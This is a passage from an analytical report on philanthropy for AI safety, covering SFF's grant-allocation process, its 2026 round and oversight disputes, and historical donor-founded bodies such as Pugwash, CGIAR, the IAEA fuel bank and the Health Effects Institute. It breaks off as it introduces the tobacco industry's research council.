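| 1 | Ana | Testing | 10 |
| 2 | Ana | Testing | 8 |
| 3 | Ben | Training | 9 |
| 4 | Ana | Dialogue | 7 |
| 5 | Ana | Testing | 6 |
| 6 | Ben | Training | 6 |
| 7 | Ana | Dialogue | 5 |
| 8 | Ana | Testing | 4 |
| 9 | Ben | Training | 4 |

Testing gets $400,000, training $300,000 and the dialogue $200,000. Ana thinks little of the training programme, but Ben's enthusiasm is enough to get it funded. A panel that had to agree might have given it nothing. If the funder trusted Ben more and gave him two steps for each of Ana's, $100,000 would move from testing to training.

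Ana can't gain influence by doubling all her numbers, because the software compares them only with one another. She could gain by understating her interest in the dialogue, in the hope that Ben would fund it. The real process partly protects against this because the recommenders talk to each other and the funder can adjust the final amounts.

SFF also creates a simulated recommender, the Synthetic Mean, by averaging everyone's curves with equal weight. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down each grant by source. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety group, got $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from one group of three recommenders and nothing from the Synthetic Mean. FAR AI, another research organisation, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the Synthetic Mean, presumably because many recommenders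 liked it moderately.

### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides its recommenders into a Main Track of six people and two tracks of three people each. Freedom Track recommenders consider how to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and Fairness Track recommenders consider how AI could help people with little power. Any recommender can support any eligible applicant. The 2026 results were far from SFF's estimates.

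| Recommended by | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10m–$20m | $13.5m |
| Freedom Track | $2m–$4m | $31.2m |
| Fairness Track | $2m–$4m | $8.0m |
| Synthetic Mean | none | $10.4m |
| Total | $14m–$28m | $63.1m |

This is partly because SFF made its estimates before Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. But Tallinn's $34.1 million alone exceeded the top estimate. The Freedom Track had also gone far over its estimate in 2025, when it recommended $14.0 million. Recommenders often chose applicants from outside their own track, so the track's name is a poor guide to where that money went. The 2026 result is therefore better evidence of how much the funders trusted three people than of a sudden interest in freedom.

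The complaints concern what happened after the recommenders finished their work. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process, can decline to handle a grant if it thinks the likely harm outweighs the benefit. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. SFC first told recommenders that the panel could approve or veto grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), that was a mistake caused by "internal confusion", and the panel has no decision-making power. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility. Manifund reports that he acknowledged delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and said that SFC had not gone ahead with some applications that evaluators wanted to fund.

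SFC says it doesn't want to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. It may be right to refuse such grants, but the algorithm's weighing of opinions matters less if the company can overrule it for reasons that aren't reflected in anyone's curves. The panel also has a conflict of interest. SFC has named only four of its members, and three of those (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) had received recommendations in 2025, so they were advising on grants to organisations that may compete with them for money.

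### Panels, regranting and open applications

In regranting, a funder gives selected individuals a budget and lets each make grants alone. SFF does this through its Speculation Grants. About 40 people each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give, and most recipients get their money within a month of approval. Manifund also runs a regranting programme.

| Method | Time | Who judges | What the public can see |
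|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation (Coefficient) | Usually 1–3 months, plus approval | Investigator and one approver | A grants list with large gaps |
| Panel and algorithm (SFF) | 6–8 months a round | 12 recommenders, weighted by funders | Amounts by track; some recommenders anonymous |
| Regranting (Manifund) | As little as a few days | One person per grant | Proposals and grants |
| Pooled fund, open applications (Transformative AI Fund) | 6–8 weeks, currently longer | One full-time head, with advisers | Quarterly reports promised, none yet |

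A regrantor can act quickly because nobody else has to agree, but then nobody checks whether a grant is a mistake or a favor to a friend. Speculation Grants are also the usual way into SFF's slower process, and applications without one rarely reach the recommenders. SFF says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, though this figure is not an acceptance rate.

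Open applications help funders find people they don't already know, but reading them takes a lot of time. A 2026 round run by grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed under Manifund, drew 581 applications for a share of $1 million and funded 33 of them, with an average grant of about $30,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, the predecessor of the Transformative AI Fund, gave out just under $35 million in more than 820 grants over nine years. Resolution's single grant is more than four times that total.

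Pooling donations doesn't guarantee a large fund. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund collected $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025. Longview promised that the fund would act on urgent opportunities within days, but is now closing it.

None of the methods is fully public. Coefficient's public database still did not list the Resolution and Tsimerman grants on 1 November, and the Transformative AI Fund had published no grants.

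People disagree about whether Coefficient could save time by copying SFF. In a comment on Coefficient's recruiting post, an occasional SFF recommender wrote that SFF's temporary staff direct millions of dollars after only a month or two on the job. The commenter argued that either this works and Coefficient could do it too, or SFF should stop. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that headhunting founders takes much more time and knowledge than choosing among applicants. The grantmaker also conceded that some good organisations were waiting for money only because Coefficient had no staff free to investigate them, which is a fairly strong argument for having other funders who decide differently.

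In an older example of the same thing, the forum post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* noted that the Center for AI Safety was getting no money from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called. SFF gave the centre $1.1 million and its political arm $1.6 million.

### Is it wise to give so much so quickly?

Coefficient mainly argues that money received today is worth more to an organisation than money received in two years, because the organisation needs time to hire people and make plans. Its head of AI safety grantmaking also thinks that transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society profoundly, may arrive within a few years. If many new donors are coming, there should be organisations ready to use their money well.

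The point about time would hold even if AI progress slowed, but it only supports giving early, because a smaller first grant also lets a founder start hiring. The case for a very large first grant depends more on recruitment. Resolution wants researchers who could work at AI companies, and few of them would leave their jobs for an organisation with six months of funding.

Deciding quickly is probably least risky when the funder already knows the recipient. Coefficient had supported Epoch AI for four years before it approved the $68 million renewal. It had no such record for Resolution or Tsimerman's institute, although it could look at what their founders had done elsewhere. There is little evidence yet on how grants of this size turn out, because Coefficient made most of its global catastrophic risk grants over $20 million in 2026. Only one other person approves a typical grant, so there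 are also fewer colleagues to catch an investigator's mistake.

The shortage of staff may itself make grants larger. Coefficient expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Investigating a $10 million grant doesn't take a hundred times as long as investigating a $100,000 one, so a busy grantmaker has a reason to prefer large grants even where several small ones might achieve more.

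Rapid growth is hard to reverse. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity, and Coefficient's renewed support is about $22.7 million a year, at least two and a half times the yearly average of its earlier support. If that money stopped after three years, Epoch would have to find another funder of similar size or lay off many staff. A final one-year grant would only postpone the problem. Resolution is more exposed because Coefficient is its only funder for now. Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources once it has shown results.

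SFF tries to reduce dependence with matching pledges, in which the funder promises to match what a recipient raises from others. In 2025 such pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended. METR's $548,000 included a matching pledge of $428,000. The pledges give other donors a reason to contribute, but the recipient doesn't get the full sum if they give too little.

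## How did earlier donors start scientific and international bodies?

Private donors helped start several international bodies before AI safety existed as a cause. They paid for early talks between Soviet and Western nuclear scientists, crop research for poor countries, workshops on climate policy and a reserve of nuclear fuel. Some of these efforts cost very little. The American branch of the Pugwash conferences, whose parent organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, sought $50,000 for 1963 and operated on about half that in most years.

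Governments later took over most of the cost of the crop research, the climate work and the fuel reserve, but nobody took over Pugwash's costs. Its organisers were still short of money years after breaking with the man who paid for the first meeting.

### Cyrus Eaton and the Pugwash conferences

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, also signed by Albert Einstein, urging scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Within days Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist with money in steel, coal and railways, offered to pay for the meeting if it took place at his lodge in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The shipowner Aristotle Onassis made a similar offer for Monte Carlo. Russell's group wanted money without conditions and planned to meet in New Delhi, according to Sachse's *Patronage Impossible* (2020). Then the Suez crisis made travel too uncertain,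 and they went back to Eaton.

Eaton flew people in from ten countries in July 1957. He also lent the scientists an office. His assistant, Betty Royon, and her staff transcribed papers, wrote up each day's discussion overnight and later sent the proceedings to heads of government. At the second conference, in Quebec in March 1958, they got through nearly 1,000 pages. In 1959 the organisers tried holding a meeting at Baden, near Vienna, without Eaton's money and staff. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who did most of the organising, thought it was less effective than the earlier ones, "probably because of the lack of proper organization". The scientists met at Eaton's lodge again that August.

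Eaton alone paid for the first two conferences. The third, in Austria in September 1958, received public money, but the Americans still had to raise their own travel costs. About a dozen donors gave $24,000, including $10,000 from Eaton.

Eaton's politics were a problem for the Pugwash conferences. He was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, compared the FBI to the Gestapo on American television and won the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. He also talked to reporters as if the conferences were his. Eugene Rabinowitch, the leading American organiser, wrote in a 1959 letter that Pugwash could ignore doubts about its respectability when trying to rouse scientists and public opinion, but that it also wanted to carry ideas between governments, and for that it needed "the trust of the 'establishments'".

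The scientists set their own agenda and resisted Eaton's attempts to change it. When he asked them to endorse Khrushchev's disarmament proposals in 1959, Rabinowitch refused. They were therefore "neutral" in one of the three senses, control of their own decisions, but they were still losing Washington's trust. Eaton's generosity also put off other donors. The Ford Foundation refused to fund Pugwash in 1960, partly because it found the group too political and partly because Eaton already seemed to be paying for it.

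That autumn the three American members of the organising committee announced in print that Eaton could attend future conferences only as a guest. The committee had already decided to remove Royon. For the next meeting, in Moscow, it planned to give her secretarial work to Vladimir Pavlichenko, a translator who worked for the KGB. The Soviet members thought their colleagues were overreacting to Eaton, without whom there would have been no meetings.

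At first, the break did little for the group's reputation. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee published a staff analysis of the conferences that included twelve pages on Eaton. An H-Diplo review still cites it among the critical accounts.

It was also expensive. Karnofsky's *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019) reports that the American branch spent all but $500 of the $21,000 it took in during 1964, and that in October 1965 it was $9,000 short of its coming expenses. Ford overcame its reluctance to give in 1965 and 1966, and at one point gave about $20,000 a year. National groups had to pay for their own scientists' travel, which kept away many people from distant countries.

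Pugwash still raises money from foundations, governments and the public. Its current and recent funders include the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation and the Cyrus Eaton Foundation.

### Did Pugwash change arms control?

Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which was looking for cases where donors had reduced the risk of catastrophe. He thought Pugwash was a strong candidate. Negotiators had credited its conferences with helping to produce the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests except underground, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against incoming missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev later told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. Karnofsky acknowledged that he hadn't reviewed a detailed case for any of these claims.

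The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the best test of the scientists' influence because the argument behind it was so counterintuitive. American scientists told their Soviet counterparts that missile defences were dangerous. If one country could shoot down some of the other's missiles, the other would build more, and both would end up worse off. Soviet leaders had tended to think that a defensive weapon threatened nobody. *Communicators in the Cold War* credits Pugwash and a smaller US-Soviet study group with a major part in changing their minds.

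*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) explains the same treaty by what the Nixon administration wanted from it, a mixture of disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union. The two accounts are compatible, since one is mainly about Moscow and the other about Washington. But Soviet leaders also had other reasons to sign, including the cost of missile defences and the fear that the Americans would build better ones. The scientists may have given them an argument for a treaty they were already coming to want.

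Pugwash's impact would be hard to establish. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019), which Karnofsky relied on, warns that the meetings were private, the organisation was complicated and there is no institutional archive. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the memories of participants, who would like to believe their work mattered. Kraft (2018) finds that historians know "remarkably little" about the impact of cross-border groups like Pugwash. Even Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book about Pugwash today, write of its "modest impact on world politics".

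The organisation's own publications make stronger claims. British Pugwash (2025) says that a 1967 meeting prepared a secret channel to North Vietnam and helped to end the war there. Robert McNamara, then the US defence secretary, later said that the channel had laid the foundation for peace talks, but the channel itself produced no agreement. The booklet also calls Ho Chi Minh the leader of the Viet Cong, when he was president of North Vietnam, so it is probably not a reliable historical source.

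At $50,000 a year (roughly $410,000 in 2019 dollars), funding Pugwash would have been worthwhile if it had even a small chance of helping with one treaty. But the same argument would justify funding almost any inexpensive talks between enemies, including useless ones.

### Rice, wheat and the handover to CGIAR

The agricultural donors could show their results much more easily. The Rockefeller Foundation began a crop research programme with the Mexican government in 1943, in which the plant breeder Norman Borlaug developed wheat that resisted disease and gave much larger harvests. In 1960 Rockefeller and the Ford Foundation started the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines. Ford paid for most of the construction, Rockefeller supplied scientists and paid the running costs, and the Philippines provided the site.

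The money paid for permanent staff, laboratories and fields, which plant breeders need because breeding a crop means growing and crossing many generations of it. In 1966 the institute released IR8, a short rice variety with a stiff stem. Traditional varieties grew tall and fell over when farmers used a lot of fertiliser, but IR8 stayed upright and put more of its growth into grain. The same year, India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed, and the Mexican programme became an international centre for maize and wheat. The two foundations then helped start institutes in Nigeria and Colombia.

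By 1969 they had a success they couldn't afford to expand. In April they brought the heads of aid agencies to the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre at Bellagio, on Lake Como. McNamara, who now ran the World Bank, also attended and became one of the main backers of a plan to share the cost. After more meetings, the World Bank and two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Development Programme, sponsored the first meeting of the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, now called CGIAR, in May 1971.

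The group was deliberately informal, with no treaty, and members decided by consensus. A committee of scientists advised on what to fund, but each government or foundation chose which institutes to support and paid them directly. The institutes kept their own boards. A ministry could therefore join without giving up control of its budget or asking its parliament to ratify anything. Members provided about $20 million in 1972, and Ford and Rockefeller remained as two of many funders.

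The foundations were handing over the funding more than the research. By then they had spent 11 years on the rice institute and 28 on the Mexican work, and governments were being asked to pay for more of what farmers were already planting.

The influence of the research is also easier to trace than that of a conversation, because breeders can identify a variety's parents and economists can estimate how much land farmers plant with it. The new wheat and rice raised harvests across much of Asia. They most helped farmers who had irrigation and could buy fertiliser, and did much less for Africa, where many people depended on other crops. Heavier use of water and chemicals caused damage that the early enthusiasts had largely overlooked.

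Many of CGIAR's public funders began to restrict their contributions to projects they chose, which made it harder for the institutes to plan work that takes decades. A council of funders and developing countries now oversees the system. Private money has become important again, and the Gates Foundation is now one of the largest supporters. O'Connor's *Philanthropy and global (dis)order* reports that progressive critics object to the foundation's influence over seeds in Africa.

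### From scientists' workshops to the climate panel

Governments and UN agencies created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and they built it differently from the body that donors had supported. Palfrey, the MacArthur Foundation president, has described the IPCC as the product of "a coalition of philanthropic and state support", but this is true only of the events leading up to it.

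Official bodies took the first step in October 1985, when the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme and the International Council of Scientific Unions held a conference at Villach, Austria. According to the International Science Council, which succeeded the last of these, the scientists concluded that people could no longer plan on the assumption that the climate would stay stable. They expected greenhouse gases to cause more warming than humans had ever experienced, and called on scientists and policymakers to start working together on responses.

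The three sponsors then created the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, to which each nominated two members. The group had very little money of its own, so private foundations supported much of its work. Warrilow (2017) recounts that workshops at Villach and Bellagio in 1987 produced the main conclusions and policy options. A participant's account published by EDF, an American environmental charity, suggests that the Advisory Group's main accomplishment may have been to provide "official auspices". With these auspices, a few scientists and campaigners could raise money from foundations, discuss what governments ought to do and publish the results under the names of two UN agencies.

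Governments had reason to dislike this, because the participants did not represent any country and had moved from describing the warming to recommending policy. Franz's *The Development of an International Agenda* describes a few "policy and science entrepreneurs" pushing for action, and shows how much events helped them. Countries had just negotiated an agreement to protect the ozone layer, and the United States was having extreme weather. By 1988 many more governments wanted a say.

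The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, with governments as its members. The United States in particular wanted government representatives involved, rather than leaving the assessment to an independent group of scientists. Governments nominate authors for the IPCC's reports, scientists write them, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. Agrawala's *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (1997) describes the panel as walking a "tightrope" between sound science and political acceptability.

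*Origin and Design*, a history of the IPCC's founding, notes that the panel's intergovernmental status gave policymakers a direct channel of influence over its work. They might use it to weaken the findings, but a minister can't dismiss a summary that the ministry's own delegates have approved sentence by sentence as easily as a report from a foundation-funded workshop. Governments had less reason to listen to the Advisory Group, although it had more freedom than the IPCC.

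The donor-funded Advisory Group faded within about two years of the IPCC's creation, but first it sponsored a 1990 report on limits to warming. The report proposed an upper limit of 2°C, beyond which the risk of grave damage would rise rapidly. This became the group's best-known number, and governments put a version of it in the Paris Agreement 25 years later. The International Science Council regards the group as an "antecedent" of the IPCC, which seems fair, although the IPCC left out much of its design.

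The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is still vulnerable to politics, even though governments control it. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the panel, according to doc.surf's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*.

### Warren Buffett's conditional $50 million

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium. A country that builds its own enrichment plant to make this fuel can use the same technology to make material for a bomb. One way to discourage countries from building such plants is to promise them fuel if their normal supplier cuts them off for political reasons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, had discussed the idea for decades without creating a reserve of its own.

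In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity founded by Ted Turner and the former US senator Sam Nunn, offered the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a uranium reserve. The offer depended on governments adding $100 million in cash or uranium, and on the IAEA approving the reserve, within two years.

The United States provided almost $50 million. The European Union pledged up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million.

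| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2006 | The charity makes the offer |
| December 2007 | The US Congress approves its share |
| March 2009 | Kuwait's pledge completes the $100m |
| December 2010 | The IAEA's board approves the bank |
| August 2015 | Kazakhstan signs the agreement to host it |
| August 2017 | The storage building opens |
| October 2019 | The first uranium arrives |

Buffett's condition resembles the all-or-nothing offer in the example of four AI companies, which might not have believed that the donor would withdraw. The governments missed the 2008 deadline, and the charity extended it. But Congress had approved the American money by then, so the deadline may have helped even though nobody enforced it. Buffett's terms didn't require any particular country to pay, so no single government could stop the project by refusing, although each could still hope that others would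 cover the cost.

Raising the money took two and a half years. It took another ten and a half to get approval, find a host, agree the legal terms, build the store and buy the fuel. Several developing countries suspected that rich ones would use the bank as an excuse to deny them enrichment technology. The board approved the bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions, and countries can use it without giving up their right to enrich. No donor could have bought that compromise, and a larger gift probably wouldn't have produced it much sooner.

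The IAEA owns and controls the bank, and neither Buffett nor the charity decides who gets fuel. The bank can hold up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large reactor. A country that draws on it must pay the market price so that the agency can replace the fuel it sells.

No country is publicly known to have bought uranium from the bank. This could be a sign of success, since a reserve can reassure countries without being used, or it could mean that the commercial market was already reliable enough. The real test is whether any government decided not to build an enrichment plant because the bank existed, but governments rarely explain such decisions. Iran was enriching uranium before Buffett offered to help fund the bank and continued afterwards.

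### Donors who keep a seat

Buffett gave his money and left. Some other donors stayed involved, alongside governments.

Turner created the United Nations Foundation, a US charity, to deliver the $1 billion he pledged in 1997. The foundation works with the UN fund described earlier to choose and manage projects, but it has its own board, which Turner chaired for many years. He planned to pay over ten years but took several years longer because much of his fortune was in Time Warner shares, whose value collapsed after the company merged with AOL. Charities waiting for Anthropic shares could face similar delays if the shares lose value.

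Gavi, which helps poor countries buy vaccines, started in 2000 with $750 million from the Gates Foundation over five years. Governments joined quickly and now supply most of its money. Because Gavi orders for many countries at once, it can promise manufacturers a large market and ask for lower prices. The Gates Foundation still has a seat on Gavi's board, alongside donor governments, countries that receive vaccines, UN agencies and vaccine makers.

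The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) launched in 2017 with $460 million from the governments of Germany, Japan and Norway, the Gates Foundation, and Wellcome, a British medical foundation. The two foundations gave about $100 million each, together 43% of the total. CEPI pays for vaccines against diseases that might cause epidemics but offer drug companies little profit. Its funders hold four of the twelve votes on its board, and independent members hold the rest.

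A foundation with an endowment can protect an institution through its difficult early years by continuing to fund it when governments change and aid budgets shrink. But a donor with one board vote may have more influence than that vote suggests if other board members worry about losing its money. The World Health Organization is an extreme case, because the Gates Foundation isn't a member state and has no vote there. O'Connor reports that the foundation is still regularly among the top two or three contributors to the organisation's budget, and that critics accuse it of driving the organisation's priorities in place of member states.

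### The cases compared

| Body | First private donors' share | Time to public money | Who controls it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash (1957) | All of the first two conferences | 14 months | Its own council |
| Rice institute (1960), later part of CGIAR | Nearly all, from two foundations | 11 years to a permanent group of public funders | Its board, within a system overseen by funders and developing countries |
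| Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (1986) | Much of the cost of its workshops; no reliable total | Official sponsors from the start | Defunct; governments control its successor |
| Fuel bank (offered 2006) | One-third of $150m | 15 months to the US money | IAEA |
| UN Foundation (1998) | All of the original $1bn | Not comparable, since it was set up to support a public body | Its own board, with UN agreement on joint projects |
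| Gavi (2000) | $750m, most of its initial money | About a year | A mixed board with one Gates seat |
| CEPI (2017) | About 43%, from two foundations | At launch | A board with an independent majority |

The size of the first donor's share does not reliably predict who ends up in control. Eaton paid for everything but couldn't get a telegram endorsed, while Buffett paid a third and asked for no say in how the bank would operate. The recipient's ability to refuse the donor's requests mattered more, and refusing was easier for a UN agency with a permanent budget than for a committee of scientists that relied on a borrowed secretary.

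The wait for public money also varied. Pugwash got some after 14 months, but it covered only one conference and didn't settle the group's finances. The rice institute waited much longer for CGIAR but got a lasting arrangement. Governments were most willing to take over when they got something they could own or use, such as a tested seed, a store of uranium, or a regular assessment of the science.

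A private conversation is harder to hand over to governments, because it becomes official once officials run it. Pugwash was useful partly because people could say things there that their governments weren't ready to say. The Soviet scientists were never entirely free to do this, since they needed permission to attend and had a KGB translator listening. But if foreign ministries had run Pugwash, it would have been another negotiation. A donor who starts something similar for AI scientists should probably expect to keep paying for it or to find other private donors, and shouldn't consider it a failure if governments don't take it over.

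### What the survivors can't show

Six of the seven bodies in the table still exist, and the seventh had a famous successor. We can't infer from this how often such projects work, because historians write about institutions that lasted or won prizes, and foundations like to publicize their successes. Nobody has a list of all the international bodies that donors tried to start, so the failure rate is unknown.

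Copying what the survivors have in common is just as risky. Suppose donors started 50 bodies and five survived, four of which had matching money from governments. If 36 of the 45 failures also had matching money, the proportion is 80% in both groups, and bodies with matching money survived no more often than those without it. Someone who studied only the five survivors could wrongly conclude that matching helped.

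Andrew Carnegie paid for buildings for two international courts, which offers a rare chance to compare similar gifts from the same donor. In 1903 he promised $1.5 million for the Peace Palace in The Hague, which still houses an international court. He also gave $100,000 for a building for the Central American Court of Justice, which five countries had created by treaty in 1907. An earthquake destroyed that building in 1910, and Carnegie paid for another. But the court still depended on governments to obey its rulings. When it ruled against Nicaragua over a treaty that gave the United States rights to a canal route and a naval base, Nicaragua rejected the decision, Washington did nothing to support it, and in 1918 the member countries let the court expire.

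Survival can also be a poor measure of success. Frank Barnaby, a former head of the Pugwash office, argued in *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30* (1987) that most international institutions do their job well for 10 to 15 years and then decline, and that the more successful ones linger longest. He thought Pugwash was already fading. Martin Kaplan, then its secretary-general, replied in *Pugwash Is Alive and Well, Thank You* that it had been getting busier for seven or eight years. Being busier doesn't necessarily mean being more useful, but Gorbachev's later tribute to the Pugwash scientists would support Kaplan's view if it was sincere. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases did rather well by Barnaby's standard, because it lasted about four years, gave its advice and disappeared when governments took up the subject.

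A first donor may also add less today than the old cases suggest. Karnofsky doubted in 2019 that leading scientists with important meetings to run would have trouble finding $500,000 a year. Such trouble seems even less likely in 2026, when Coefficient can approve $10 million in 12 days. Eaton's money mattered because Russell's group had tried several rich people and got mostly refusals. A donor deserves less credit for funding a body that others would gladly have funded, however successful it becomes.

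## Can a research body take industry money and stay credible?

A company that pays for research on its own products can lose a great deal from an unwelcome result, unlike Warren Buffett, who had little to lose from the uranium reserve he helped fund. Readers of the research know this. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) studies air pollution with money from vehicle makers and their regulator, and it has kept the support of both for over 45 years. Tobacco companies also paid for research bodies, one of which helped the industry mislead smokers for four decades. The World Health Organization refused to work with another before it had made any grants.

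### How the Health Effects Institute works

In 1977, changes to the Clean Air Act required American vehicle companies to test whether their emissions harmed health. The companies were on bad terms with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Greenbaum (2022), who was president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), calls the result "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. *Automotive Emissions Research*, by Kennedy and Crumbly, quotes a congressman who complained in 1978 that short-term fights over standards were clouding the bigger question of whether better air would improve anyone's health. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for an alternative, and HEI opened in 1980.

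The EPA and the companies traditionally each pay half of the core budget of the Health Effects Institute (HEI). EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) puts the government's grant at $25 million for 2015 to 2020. An equal split makes it harder for either side to dismiss a result. If HEI finds that exhaust is more dangerous than people thought, the companies can't easily claim that the EPA bought the finding, because they paid for it too.

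The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must both approve the members of the Health Effects Institute's board, so either side can block a director it distrusts. Directors can't be affiliated with any sponsor. The first chair, who stayed until 2001, was Archibald Cox. He was the Watergate prosecutor who was fired on President Nixon's orders, so nobody could easily accuse him of giving in to pressure.

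The Health Effects Institute's board appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. The Research Committee picks studies by open competition and supervises them. The Review Committee judges the finished reports, because scientists who chose a study and supervised it for years may want it to look good. The institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies* bar sponsors' employees from both committees. Sponsors can suggest topics and comment on a draft call for proposals, but can't apply for the money or help decide who gets it. There are a few exceptions. For example, a sponsor's employee with the right expertise may join a laboratory visit or act as an outside reviewer of a special report.

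HEI publishes all the results of the research it funds, whichever side they favour, along with the Review Committee's critique of each study. Scientists may also publish in journals, but they must give HEI a full report on every analysis, which makes it hard to leave out an awkward one. The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) adds that outside auditors check studies likely to affect regulation.

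HEI doesn't take policy positions. It estimates how many more people die where the air is dirtier, but it doesn't recommend a legal limit. Greenbaum explains that the board feared people would read later results as a defence of positions HEI had already taken.

*Air Quality Standards* (1986), an early review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that EPA and industry officials both considered HEI's work credible and objective. These officials represented HEI's funders, so their views are weak evidence of what environmental groups or the public thought, but the institute's purpose was to win over two hostile funders. The EPA rated at least 44% of the research highly relevant to current policy. Letting independent scientists choose the studies may partly explain why the share wasn't higher.

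### The reanalysis of two air pollution studies

HEI's hardest test concerned two studies of fine particles, which are specks of soot and other matter less than 2.5 micrometres across. *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (Dockery and colleagues, 1993) followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. A much larger study of American Cancer Society data found a difference of 17%.

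In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these studies to set its first limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress attacked the methods, and some demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) says that Harvard and the Cancer Society asked the institute to organise an independent check, while the EPA says that the request came from itself, Congress and industry. All of them probably wanted the check, but only Harvard and the Cancer Society could hand over the data.

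HEI's board appointed an expert panel, which chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa through a competition. The team first compared a sample of the original records with the data the researchers had analysed. It found a few minor errors and then recalculated the main results. The table shows them as relative risks, where 1.26 means a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city.

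| Study | People | Gap in fine particles between cleanest and dirtiest city | Original relative risk | Krewski's team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 8,111 in 6 cities | 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 552,138 in 154 cities (particle data for 50) | 24.5 micrograms per cubic metre | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The team then tested whether the link would disappear when it added factors missing from the original analyses, such as physical activity and marital status, and city-level factors such as income and the number of hospital beds. Most made little difference. The team could not audit the original air quality data for the larger study, so it built its own set from historical records and got essentially the same result.

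Some of the tests weakened the result. The link shrank when the team allowed for the fact that neighbouring cities tend to have similar air and similar death rates, and also when it included sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil that was itself associated with deaths. In the Six Cities data, accounting for the fall in particle levels over time reduced the link substantially, but it remained statistically significant. People who hadn't finished high school seemed to suffer more from the pollution. Krewski's team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

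This is good evidence that HEI's rules can work. The companies that paid half of its budget had a strong reason to want the 1997 limits to look unfounded, and HEI confirmed the science behind them. But the EPA paid the other half and got the answer it needed. The sulphur dioxide finding is useful for judging HEI's independence from the government, because HEI published it even though it complicated the EPA's case.

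The argument continued after the reanalysis. In 2013 the House science committee, under a Republican chairman, subpoenaed the EPA for the underlying data. HealthDay's *EPA May Stop Assessing Health Benefits When Setting Air Pollution Rules* (2026) reported in January that the agency planned to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles, calling the estimates too uncertain. The EPA replied that it was still considering the effects on health. Greenbaum had said HEI would have failed if nobody used its work to make better decisions, but a research body can't force a government to use its findings.

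The balance between public and industry funding at the Health Effects Institute (HEI) is also shifting. Greenbaum's testimony to Congress, *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* (2012), described HEI's funding as "joint and balanced". HEI's *Annual Report 2025* shows that EPA grants for the air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed near $5.3 million. If all the industry money went to that programme, the EPA's share would be only 30%. The true share is probably higher, since oil companies also support HEI's separate energy programme. The EPA was still the largest funder overall because it more than doubled its payments for energy research, to $5.1 million.

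### The Council for Tobacco Research

In December 1953, as newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. A few weeks later they announced a research committee in an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. The companies provided all its funding, roughly in proportion to their cigarette sales.

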